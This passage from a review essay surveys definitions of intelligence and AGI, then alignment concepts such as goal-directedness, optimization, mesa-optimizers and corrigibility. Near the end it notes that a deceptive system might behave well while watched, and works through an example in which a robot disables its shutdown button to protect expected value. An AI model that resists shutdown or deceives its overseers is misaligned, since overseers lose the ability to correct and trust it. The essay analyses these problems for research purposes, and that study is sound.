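Kristinn Thórisson, one of the editors, kept Wang's condition of insufficient knowledge and resources and added to it, proposing that intelligence is "discretionarily constrained adaptation" under that condition. One would expect refinements like this if a field were converging, but most of the other commentators mentioned here defended an alternative.

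The exchange didn't settle which definition to use, and Wang kept his, but it made the source of the disagreement clearer. Wang and Sutton could agree on everything a particular machine does and still disagree about whether the definition should mention the machine's limits. More experiments on the machine wouldn't resolve that disagreement, though they might show which definition leads to better research.

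### One definition for people and machines

In 2024, Gignac and Szodorai tried to bring psychologists and AI researchers together by defining human intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to achieve new goals successfully through perception and thought. They defined artificial intelligence the same way, except that the system uses computation instead of perception and thought.

The word "maximal" helps answer Burt's objection about zeal and industry, because the definition concerns what someone can do with full effort rather than what they usually do. It also puts Gignac and Szodorai on Legg and Hutter's side of the efficiency dispute, since a system with high capacity is intelligent however much computation it uses. But the word "new" brings them closer to Chollet. They distinguish intelligence from achievement and expertise, which come from training on the relevant task, and in 2024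 they thought the evidence from AI systems mostly showed achievement and expertise.

They also wanted AI researchers to adopt psychologists' standards for reliable and valid tests, and to treat general intelligence in machines as whatever their performances on different tasks have in common. This would apply Spearman's method to machines. But the correlations would depend on which machines researchers tested, and many language models share much of their training data and design.

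It is also hard to know what is new to a machine. A psychologist can usually assume that a child hasn't practiced a particular puzzle, but outsiders rarely know everything in a language model's training data. Unpublished games like those in ARC-AGI-3 partly solve this problem, because a model can't have memorized them. But it may have trained on thousands of similar games, and Gignac and Szodorai's definition doesn't specify how similar a game can be before it no longer counts as new.

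## Definitions of artificial general intelligence, 2023 to 2026

Universal intelligence, Chollet's efficiency, and Gignac and Szodorai's capacity are all matters of degree, with no set threshold for a machine to reach. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means such a threshold, somewhere around human ability. In the 2020s, forecasters published estimates of when AGI would arrive, policy analysts built scenarios on those estimates, and OpenAI and Microsoft signed a contract under which some payments would end once OpenAI had reached AGI.

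*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper on military technology by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed. In 2001 Shane Legg, who didn't know Gubrud's paper, came up with the same phrase for a book by Ben Goertzel. Legg meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. He now works at Google DeepMind and co-wrote all three of the DeepMind papers discussed below.

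### Levels of AGI

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) started from nine existing definitions, as Legg and Hutter had started from seventy-one. The nine ranged from the Turing test to a claim by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig that the language models of 2023 were already AGI. Morris and colleagues concluded that a definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, which makes consciousness irrelevant. They also concluded that a definition should leave out physical tasks and count what a system could do even if nobody has deployed it.

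"Levels of AGI" rates systems on a scale to measure progress toward AGI instead of setting a single endpoint. A general system's level depends on how well it does on most cognitive tasks.

| Level | Performance required on most tasks |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging AGI | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| 2. Competent AGI | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert AGI | At least the 90th percentile |
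| 4. Exceptional AGI (at first called "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman AGI | Better than all humans |

The percentiles cover only adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English writing is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI. These models wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but were below that level on most other tasks, including mathematics.

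The stated rule requires a system to perform well only at "most" tasks, so one that beats 95 percent of skilled adults at sixty tasks out of a hundred and can't do the other forty at all is an Expert AGI. Morris and colleagues partly prevent this by requiring certain abilities for generality, such as learning new tasks and knowing when to ask for help, but a system could still have large gaps elsewhere.

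Morris and colleagues also place rival definitions on the scale. They put Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's at Emerging, Legg's at Competent, and OpenAI's, which concerns outperforming people at work, at Exceptional. If that works, the rivals have been disagreeing about where to draw the line on a single scale, which would be real convergence. But some of the placements are hard to believe. Mustafa Suleyman proposed giving a system $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1 million. Morris and colleagues put this at Competent, the level they define by the median skilled adult, who can't turn $100,000 into $1 million in that time. Chollet's definition doesn't fit on the scale, because it measures how little a system needs in order to learn.

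Other papers propose different scales. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, offer five levels of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that Morris and colleagues had treated every system as either narrow or general. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) has levels from AAI-0 to AAI-4 with numerical thresholds. Its "Self-Improving AI" level, for example, requires at least seven consecutive days of measured improvement in at least one domain.

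Morris and colleagues acknowledged a more practical problem with the original scale. Nobody could classify systems unambiguously without a standard set of tasks, which didn't exist. In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues, including Morris and Legg, published a plan for creating one. They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Testers would give a system private tasks for each faculty, give a large sample of people the same tasks under the same conditions, and report the share of people the system outperforms.

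Since 2023, the comparison group has changed from adults with the relevant skill to a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. On a task that involves reading a company's accounts, a system now only has to beat half of that sample, rather than half of the people who know how to read accounts.

In another way, the new standard is harder to meet than it looks. Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median on all ten faculties as matching the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. But if the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. Human abilities are correlated, so the real share would be larger, but almost certainly still far below half.

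The profiles published so far describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues don't think existing benchmarks are good enough to profile real systems, especially for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public competition to build the missing tests.

A few months later, Legg and Hutter both returned to the idea of a continuum in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). The paper places AGI partway along a scale of machine intelligence that ends at "Universal AI", the theory that Hutter built around AIXI. Artificial superintelligence, a system more capable than large organizations of people, falls between the two. The paper suggests that AI may bring a series of transformations rather than one great step at human level. If so, the exact position of the AGI line matters less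 than the amount of argument about it implies.

### Ten abilities at ten percent each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) keeps a single threshold. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, it uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a hierarchy of human abilities that psychologists developed over a century of analyzing test scores. One of its thirty-three authors is Gary Marcus, whose own definition was among the nine that Morris and colleagues had reviewed.

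They test ten abilities, each worth 10 percent of the total.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From recognizing words to composing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
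| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from experience | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling fluently, without making things up | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
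| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favor breadth, and other choices would give other totals. Leaving out long-term memory storage raises GPT-5 to 57 out of 90, or 63 percent. Multiplying the ten scores together, so that strength in one ability can't make up for the absence of another, gives both models zero. These choices affect only how close a model seems to be to AGI, which requires 100 percent and therefore full marks in every ability.

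A well-educated adult probably wouldn't score 100 percent on the test from Hendrycks and colleagues. The sample questions cover the role of the Guardian Council in Iran, the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want to test abilities that educated individuals frequently have, not the combined knowledge of all of them. But each educated person lacks some of what the others know, so there may be nobody who would get a perfect score.

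DeepMind's framework, like that of Hendrycks and colleagues, has ten parts and comes from psychology, and both include reasoning, memory and perception. Speed is a tenth of the score for Hendrycks and colleagues. Burnell and colleagues leave it out of DeepMind's ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and networks, though they want testers to measure it separately. DeepMind also lists metacognition and attention as separate faculties, while neither is among Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities.

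### OpenAI's charter and the Microsoft contract

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An advantage of this definition is that people already measure economic value. Morris and colleagues point out that some signs of intelligence have no clear price, and that a capable system might earn nothing for legal or social reasons. They also assume that OpenAI didn't mean physical work, since the company had closed its robotics division in 2021.

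OpenAI's contract with Microsoft tied commercial rights and payments to the arrival of AGI. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) announced in October 2025, Microsoft would have exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property until AGI arrived. Until then, developers could get OpenAI's models only through Microsoft's cloud, and OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would end when AGI arrived or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would declare when AGI had arrived, and an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration.

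Under the contract, AGI was whatever OpenAI declared and the panel confirmed. This resembles Boring's definition of intelligence, with the panel in place of the tests. The announcement gave no standard for the panel to apply. OpenAI stood to save money if the panel confirmed AGI early, and Microsoft if it did so late, which is presumably why they wanted outsiders to decide.

The panel lost its most financially important role in April 2026, when the companies amended the agreement. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026), this was at least the third revision since the start of 2025. OpenAI (2026) said that its payments would now run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage and up to a total cap. Microsoft's license runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. The announced terms set dates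 and a payment cap without mentioning AGI.

### Three definitions applied to GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, a leading model in December 2026, learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in no more moves than the human baseline when it could keep its reasoning between moves. This result matters much more under some of the three definitions than under others.

Skill at these games is important for Morris and colleagues because learning new tasks is one of their conditions for generality. For Hendrycks and colleagues, it mainly affects the score for on-the-spot reasoning. GPT-5 already had 7 of those 10 points, so full marks would raise its total from 57 to 60. Under OpenAI's charter, such skill counts for almost nothing, since hardly anyone earns a living by playing these games.

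Genewein and colleagues list other results from 2026 that are closer to paid work. OpenAI's systems constructed a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. They also produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, found and checked nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, and drafted patches for those flaws. Genewein and colleagues credit these results to OpenAI and not to a particular model, so the list is only a rough guide to GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities. The results are also in mathematics and software, where AI has done especially well.

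The last column gives the verdicts for a hypothetical case in which the missing tests have been run, to separate the effect of the definitions from the lack of data. In this case, the tests show that the model beats 90 percent of skilled adults at most cognitive tasks, works without supervision and picks up new tasks quickly, but retains nothing from one day to the next and can't do physical work.

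| Definition | Verdict on present evidence | What is missing | Verdict with the imagined data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | At least Emerging AGI, probably Competent or higher | Percentiles among skilled adults on a standard set of tasks | Expert AGI, if learning within a task is enough |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Undecided | Scores on the ten abilities, especially memory storage | Not AGI, with at most 90% |
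| OpenAI's charter | Undecided | Comparisons with workers across the economy | AGI if only cognitive work counts; uncertain otherwise |
| The October 2025 contract | Not AGI without a declaration and the panel's agreement | Nothing except a decision | The same |

Most of the uncertainty in the second column comes from missing data. Hendrycks and colleagues scored only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and because their definition isn't an automatic test, somebody has to assess each later model by hand. The disagreement in the last column would remain after any further testing of the model, because the definitions differ on whether one serious gap is enough to rule out AGI and whether work includes physical tasks.

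Test results also depend on what counts as part of the model. GPT-6.2 Astra did much worse on the same games when the software kept only the notes the model saved. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its tools, though they admit this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. A tester who counts saved notes as memory might also give the model some of the 10 points that GPT-5 didn't get.

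### How definitions move forecasts

In an April 2026 report for the research organization RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues reviewed AGI forecasts and found eight definitions in use. One defines AGI as AI that matches the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, another as AI that can automate nearly all AI research, and a third as AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Language models drafted most of the report's text, and the researchers directed and checked it.

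The forecasts depend heavily on the target.

| Target | Earlier median | Later median |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence, survey of AI researchers | 2060 (asked in 2022) | 2047 (asked in 2023) |
| Full automation of labor, same surveys | 2164 (asked in 2022) | 2116 (asked in 2023) |
| AGI, on the forecasting site Metaculus | about 2070 (in 2020) | about 2033 (in early 2026) |

In the 2023 survey, the median forecasts for two descriptions of very advanced AI were 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues say in their summary that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would make it a different and later event. Further on, they list the same gap as an example of how much the framing of a question affects the answer. If this second explanation is right, the gap partly reflects how unstable the respondents' opinions were.

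The review also describes high-level machine intelligence as machines outperforming humans at every task. Elsewhere it uses a much lower standard, that machines carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. Aguilera Briones, citing the same survey, gives a version of the first description, in which machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A reader who applied the 2047 date to the lower standard would conclude that researchers were more pessimistic than they were.

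Metaculus, a forecasting site, needs criteria that somebody can check, so it has to define AGI more narrowly than people usually do. A narrower definition is easier to meet, which is partly why its forecast date is earlier.

Sarma and colleagues suggest asking separately when a capability will first exist, when people will use it widely, and when it will measurably change society. These dates can be far apart. After American factories first adopted electricity, productivity gains took two to four decades to appear across the sector, although software spreads faster. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right.

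Agreeing on a definition wouldn't settle everything, however. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. One survey in 2025 asked about an event with hardly any ambiguity, whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave it about an 81 percent chance, and another quarter only 30 percent. They weren't confused about what a prize problem is. (The lower figure already looks too cautious after OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes, which concerns the same equations as one of the problems.)

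### Can AGI have a definition at all?

Some papers from 2026 examine the disagreement itself. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that single-sentence definitions can't work. "Human-level" fails because people vary enormously and are good mainly at the tasks their surroundings have prepared them for. "Can solve any problem" fails because some problems have no algorithmic solution, and if those are excluded, the definition depends entirely on the choice of what to exclude. "Can learn anything" conflicts with the no-free-lunch theorem, which critics had raised against universal intelligence.

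Majumdar instead proposes calling a system general only relative to four things: a set of tasks, how often each task comes up, how testers score success, and a budget of computing, data, time and tools. This seems right and provides a useful checklist. Morris and colleagues specify the scoring but not the tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues specify the tasks and their weights but no computing budget. In OpenAI's charter, the weights come from the economy and may shift as AI makes some work cheap. Similarly, the ranking of agents by universal intelligence depends on the reference machine, which determines the weights.

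Still, a sentence that needs more detail can be meaningful. "She is a good driver" also leaves out the roads, the weather and the car.

Majumdar also proves that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can make a system no longer qualify as AGI. If a small change means replacing a few tasks, this matters only for systems close to the pass mark. A system that needs to succeed on 90 percent of tasks and succeeds on 95 percent will still pass if 1 percent of them are replaced. The result is more worrying if a small change means altering every task slightly, for instance by rephrasing each question, because a system might then fail all of them even though they look almost the same as before. Only testing can show whether a particular model is fragile in this way.

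A further result, based on Henry Rice's theorem about programs in general, is that no algorithm can correctly certify AGI in every case. The theorem also implies that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it sorts lists correctly, yet programmers prove that particular sorting programs work. Testers can also sample tasks at random once someone has fixed the mix. If a model succeeds on 950 of 1,000 tasks sampled this way, its true success rate is very probably between 93 and 97 percent, and most people would accept that as good enough.

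Aguilera Briones attributes the dispute over defining AGI to values rather than logic, and applies Gallie's account of contested concepts. Because calling a system "AGI" praises it, and the concept has several parts and remains open to revision, he predicts that evidence about capabilities won't end the dispute by itself. Gallie also required rival definitions to share an exemplar, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether definitions of AGI do. AGI arguably meets this requirement better than intelligence does, because nearly all definitions of AGI refer to human beings.

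To show how much the choice of definition matters, Aguilera Briones tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It is persuasive partly because it mixes standards. The phrase "a well-educated adult" recalls the demanding test of Hendrycks and colleagues, but "many" drops the requirement to cover every ability. Aguilera Briones chose, grouped and scored the definitions himself, and he says others still need to repeat the exercise.

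His prediction is probably too strong for verdicts on whether a given system is AGI, even if it is right about definitions. A machine that surpassed every person at every task, learned faster than any of them and remembered everything it learned would count as AGI for Morris, Hendrycks and OpenAI, even if each kept a different definition. The dispute matters most for systems with uneven abilities, like the present ones.

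Chen hopes to end the debate with one definition for people and machines, based on predicting the future and benefiting from the predictions. He argues that "more intelligent" should mean the same thing when we compare two people as when we compare two AI systems, because otherwise one word would cover two concepts. But Carnap, his main authority, accepted that outcome for probability. Carnap found that people used the word both for how strongly evidence supports a claim and for how often something happens in the long run, and he concluded that no broader concept covers both. Chen's definition also has two parts, which can rank the same pair differently. A weather model may predict frost better than any farmer, while the farmer benefits more from knowing about it, so ranking them requires deciding how much weight to give each part.

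### Definitions for a purpose

A simpler response is that a working definition only has to serve its purpose. Carnap took this view of explication, and Aguilera Briones likewise asks what a concept of AGI has to accomplish. The definitions look much better by this standard. Hendrycks and colleagues' profile is good for finding a model's weaknesses, and GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage is informative whether or not the total matters to the reader. Morris and colleagues' levels are good for describing progress without declaring that AGI has been achieved. A narrow definition suits forecasters because they need something they can check.

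This answers the complaint that there are too many definitions, but it doesn't help much when people apply a verdict reached for one use to another, which they do because all the definitions share a name. In policy exercises in 2024, participants' recommendations varied widely with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Different parties also have different purposes. The October 2025 contract needed an outside panel because a definition that served OpenAI's purpose might not have served Microsoft's, and Aguilera Briones wants any public standard to come with a record of who wrote it, who profits from it and who may revise it.

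*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that researchers should give up AGI as a goal, and its table of definitions helps to explain why. One definition requires reliability comparable to human intelligence, while another requires a machine that is better than the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. People already do without the term for some purposes. Sarma and colleagues note that the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind call for extra precautions when a model reaches specific dangerous capabilities, whether or not anyone would call it general.

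## Goal-directedness, optimization and corrigibility in alignment writing, 2015 to 2022

A list of a model's dangerous capabilities doesn't show what the model will use them for, so alignment researchers also talk about goals, optimization, and whether a system would let people correct it. They used these ideas in arguments for years without agreeing on definitions, and in 2018 one organization described clarifying such ideas as its main work.

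### The case for deconfusion

Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, called this work "deconfusion" in *2018 update* (Soares 2018). He meant getting to the point where one can think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. At ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides, which seems to give 8 = 0. At twenty he no longer had this problem, because he had learned concepts that Georg Cantor and other mathematicians had worked out long before.

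Soares thought researchers couldn't yet name the alignment problem precisely, and that doing so would be much of the work of solving it. Nobody needs to worry about Deep Blue taking over the world, however much computing power it gets, because it reasons only about a chessboard. Some dangers seem to begin when a system reasons about the real world, but Soares couldn't say what that meant. A hunter-gatherer who believes the forest is full of spirits has a very inaccurate picture of reality, but it still seems to be a picture of reality in a way that a model of a chessboard isn't.

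This is also the reason for proposing definitions before anyone can test them. You can't build a test for something if you don't know what you are looking for. One of MIRI's examples of progress was logical induction, a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved yet. Soares wrote that machine learning researchers don't use it and aren't supposed to. He was excited because nobody could have written down such a theory a few years earlier. He admitted that people would have to recognize this kind of progress mostly from abstract arguments, with few demonstrations to support them.

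Researchers in 2018 had no AI systems of the kind they were worried about, which made it hard to tell a good definition from a bad one. Soares pointed to Michael Faraday, whose intuitions about electricity and magnetism filled hundreds of pages of laboratory notes until James Clerk Maxwell expressed them in a few equations. But Faraday had magnets and coils of wire, so he could test an intuition and find out the same day if it was wrong. He is also a selected example, because we remember him for intuitions that turned out well.

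In the same update, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new results private by default. Soares feared that deconfusion might also help people build more powerful AI, and he had noticed that researchers thought more freely when they didn't have to worry about publishing. He listed the loss of outside feedback as a drawback. This drawback is serious for definitions, because people can't refine or refute a definition they haven't seen.

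Much of the public discussion took place on the forum LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum. The meaning of "deconfusion" soon broadened. LessWrong's *Deconfusion* page gives a narrow meaning, the branch of research MIRI described, and a broad one that covers any subject.

### Goal-directedness

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher then at Berkeley, started the public discussion of goal-directedness in a series of posts. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) begins with the common argument that a very intelligent AI will make long-term plans to achieve its goals, and so will end up working against us if those goals are even slightly wrong. The argument assumes that the AI has goals, and Shah wanted to know what that means.

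Shah compared two programs that play tic-tac-toe perfectly. One searches through the possible continuations for the best move, and the other looks up each position in a table. They make the same moves, but suppose the rules change so that whoever gets three in a row loses. The searching program, which consults the rules, still plays perfectly. The table program keeps making three in a row and loses to any attentive opponent. Shah suggested that a system is goal-directed if, for some goal, we can predict what it will do in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve that goal.

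He presented this as an intuition rather than a definition, because he didn't know how to say what counts as a goal. "Follow this exact table" shouldn't count, and neither should "pick actions that start with the letter A". A program can search for actions that start with A without being goal-directed in the sense he cared about. Many people are goal-directed, although nobody has found a goal written down in their brains. So he thought internal search was neither necessary nor sufficient for goal-directedness.

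Shah also raised the possibility that "goal-directed" describes our ignorance of a system. If you know nothing about a program that plays a video game, "it will do whatever wins" may be your best prediction. Once you know that OpenAI Five, which played the game Dota 2, trained only against itself, you can predict that it will cope badly with tricks it never used on itself, such as standing still to turn invisible. Calling a system goal-directed only because we have no better model of it is a poor reason to expect it to seize power.

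In his next post, Shah argued that the most obvious formal definition, which counts an agent as goal-directed if it maximizes the expected value of some utility function (a numerical score for outcomes), excludes nothing, because every behavior maximizes some utility function. A robot that only twitches maximizes the function that gives 1 to the exact history of twitches it produces and 0 to every other history. The definition draws on arguments about exploitable preferences. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap, can lose three cents and end up with the fruit they started with. The arguments show that an agent without such preferences acts as if it were maximizing expected utility. Since the twitching robot does that too, Shah did not think they showed that a very capable AI would be goal-directed.

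Several people tried to repair the definition. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), Ronny Fernandez accepted Shah's logic but thought he had missed a connection. Fernandez proposed that a system is goal-directed if the most efficient way to describe it is as maximizing a utility function. For a chess program, "it wants to win at chess" is much shorter than a description of how the program works. The utility function for the twitching robot has to list every twitch, so it is no shorter than a description of the motors.

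Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, proposed a fully formal version. A *policy* is a complete rule for what to do in every situation. Roughly, a policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if, for some utility function and some set of starting beliefs,

K(π′) ≥ (cost of the beliefs) + K(U) + g

for every policy π′ that achieves at least as much expected utility. Here K is Kolmogorov complexity, U is the utility function, and the cost of the beliefs measures how far they depart from a standard simplicity-weighted starting point. In words, anyone who wants to match this policy needs a program at least g bits longer than it takes to specify what the policy is after. The trick that turned the twitching robot into a maximizer earns nothing here, because the robot's program is about as short as its supposed goal.

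Kosoy also showed that if two policies pursue the same goal, the one with the higher score achieves more of it. Some policy with a short program does at least as well as the lower scorer, but every policy that does at least as well as the higher scorer needs a longer program. The policy with the short program must therefore do worse than the higher scorer, and so must the lower scorer. Because the definition uses program lengths, it depends on the reference machine, as universal intelligence does.

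In 2020, Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, instead described goal-directedness using six traits, each a matter of degree: awareness of oneself as part of the world, planning, choosing plans by their consequences, sensitivity to large or distant effects, internal unity, and flexibility when circumstances change. He also wanted to describe goals in terms of the system's internal concepts rather than as scores for states of the world.

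### Five tests from a literature review

In January 2021, Adam Shimi and his coauthors reviewed this literature and related work from philosophy and psychology. Like Legg and Hutter, they looked for recurring ideas. They found five, which they used to test definitions instead of combining them into a definition of their own.

- **What goals are.** Not every utility function can count as a goal.
- **Explainability.** The more goal-directed a system is, the better we can predict it from its goals, compared with predicting it from its mechanism.
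- **Generalization.** A more goal-directed system adapts better when its surroundings change.
- **Far-sightedness.** A more goal-directed system considers consequences further in the future.
- **Efficiency.** A more goal-directed system pursues its goal more efficiently. It doesn't have to succeed, beyond a minimum that lets us see what the goal is. A bad chess player wants to win as much as a good one does.

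The explainability test comes mainly from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we should treat a system as having beliefs and desires when doing so lets us predict its behavior better, or with less effort, than studying its physics or design. In one formal experiment on this idea, Laurent Orseau and two colleagues compared explanations of simple movements through a toy world. Their method classified running in circles as the behavior of a device and going straight to a particular place as the behavior of an agent.

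Generalization has the broadest support. Psychologists and neuroscientists have distinguished goal-directed behavior from habit for more than fifty years, and they too study what happens when circumstances change and a habit stops working.

Far-sightedness has much narrower support, because almost nobody outside alignment treats it as essential. A psychologist would call a mouse goal-directed even if it cared only about the next piece of cheese. Alignment researchers care about long-term plans because those are where the danger is. Shimi and his coauthors acknowledged this but still included far-sightedness as a test, while they left out self-awareness because only Ngo required it. Both decisions are defensible, but they depend on whose writing the review covered, a problem that Trifonov's count of definitions of life also had.

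"Literature Review on Goal-Directedness" (2021) judged the ideas of Fernandez and Kosoy the most promising. Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as having goals when that helps predict its behavior, did well on explainability and generalization. But it didn't specify what a goal is or how much better the predictions have to be for a system to count as goal-directed. People also take the stance too readily. In the 1960s, for example, users became attached to ELIZA, a very simple program that turned their own sentences into questions.

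Shah's table for tic-tac-toe shows how far apart the definitions remained.

| Definition | What makes a system goal-directed | The lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Beliefs and desires predict it best | Yes under the usual rules, if "it wants to win" is easier to use than the table |
| Shah | A goal predicts it in new circumstances | No, because it fails when the rules change |
| Fernandez | Utility maximization describes it most efficiently | Probably yes under the usual rules |
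| Kosoy | Matching it takes a longer program than stating its goal | The same score as the searching program under the usual rules |
| Ngo | Six traits, including planning | No, because it doesn't plan |

Part of this disagreement disappears once everyone agrees on which situations to consider. If those situations include changed rules, the table and the searching program behave differently, and definitions based on behavior can distinguish them. But a bigger table could cover the changed rules too, and an even bigger one could cover the next change.

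### Behavior or structure

The remaining disagreement is about whether goal-directedness is a property of a system's behavior or of its internal workings. Shimi had argued in 2020 that it is a property of behavior. In reply to the literature review, Ngo gave three reasons for concentrating on how goal-directedness arises. Researchers couldn't observe the behavior of AGI because no AGI existed. A deceptive system might behave well while people were watching. If somebody built a dangerous goal-directed system, they would need to know which part of the training had made it so.

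Shimi answered that researchers need to define something before asking how training produces it. He hoped they would examine a system's internals as well as its behavior, and use the definition to predict what the system would do in situations nobody had yet seen.

That narrows the dispute considerably. Both men wanted to look inside the system and predict its behavior, but they still disagreed about a giant lookup table that handles every situation as well as a planner would. Block had used such a table to argue against the Turing test, and Legg and Hutter had replied that they didn't care how it worked. Ngo did care, partly because knowing how a system works may be the only warning one gets.

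### Optimization

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who cofounded MIRI, had proposed a measure of optimization in 2008. Rank all the possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them. Then find the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one that happened:

optimization in bits = log₂(1 / that share).

A librarian who puts ten books in alphabetical order has achieved one arrangement out of 3,628,800, which is about 21.8 bits of optimization. This assumes that every arrangement is equally likely. If readers usually put books back where they belong, and the shelf would have been in order one time in four without the librarian, the figure is 2 bits. Somebody has to supply both a preference ordering and a baseline to calculate this measure of optimization. One difference Shah gave between optimization and goal-directedness is that optimization requires a known preference ordering, which he didn't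 want to assume the agent had.

In 2018 Daniel Filan, then also at Berkeley, used a bottle cap to show a problem with defining optimizers by their effects. The cap keeps water in the bottle, and without the cap the water would probably end up somewhere else. Such a definition could therefore count the cap as an optimizer, even though it can't find new ways to contain water.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four colleagues, excluded the cap by defining an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside the system. They needed the definition because they worried that training, which is a search for a network that performs well, might find a network that also searches, but for something slightly different. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer.

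Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) dropped the requirements for an internal search and a separate agent. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a large set of starting states toward a much smaller set of target states, even when disturbed. A growing tree qualifies because it will grow around an obstacle or replace a lost branch, but a capped bottle of water doesn't, because spilled water won't return to the bottle.

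The table adds a chess program that searches many moves ahead but evaluates positions so badly that it always loses. The entries for Yudkowsky's measure treat the water in the bottle and the fully grown tree as outcomes somebody prefers, and compare them with every other way the same matter could be arranged.

| System | Yudkowsky: improbably good outcome | Hubinger and colleagues: internal search | Flint: returns to a target |
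|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | Yes | No | No |
| Tree | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hopeless chess program | No | Yes | No |

Each definition gives a different column. The definitions seem to pick out three different things that often occur together: an impressive result, a method of producing it, and resistance to disturbance. Someone worried about mesa-optimizers has good reason to care about the hopeless chess program, because better training might fix its evaluations while leaving its search intact.

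Flint believed that optimizing systems included all goal-directed agents and much else. Shimi and his coauthors doubted that all goal-directed systems qualified, because one can be too incompetent to reach its target reliably. They also doubted that every optimizing system is goal-directed. A tree, or a procedure that computes the square root of 2 by repeated small corrections, is an optimizing system but hardly passes all their tests for goal-directedness. So even if everyone had accepted Flint's definition of an optimizing system, it wouldn't have settled what goal-directedness is.

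### Corrigibility

Soares and three colleagues, including Yudkowsky, introduced corrigibility in a 2015 paper of that name. They wrote that a corrigible system tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive them. They also required it to repair broken safety measures, or at least report the damage, and to make sure any successors it builds are correctable too.

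They then tried to derive part of this mathematically, using an agent with a shutdown button. Suppose a factory robot's normal work is worth 10 to it and shutting down is worth 0. There is a 50% chance that somebody will press the button, and disabling the button loses 1 unit of value. Leaving the button alone is worth 5 on average and disabling it is worth 9, so the robot disables it.

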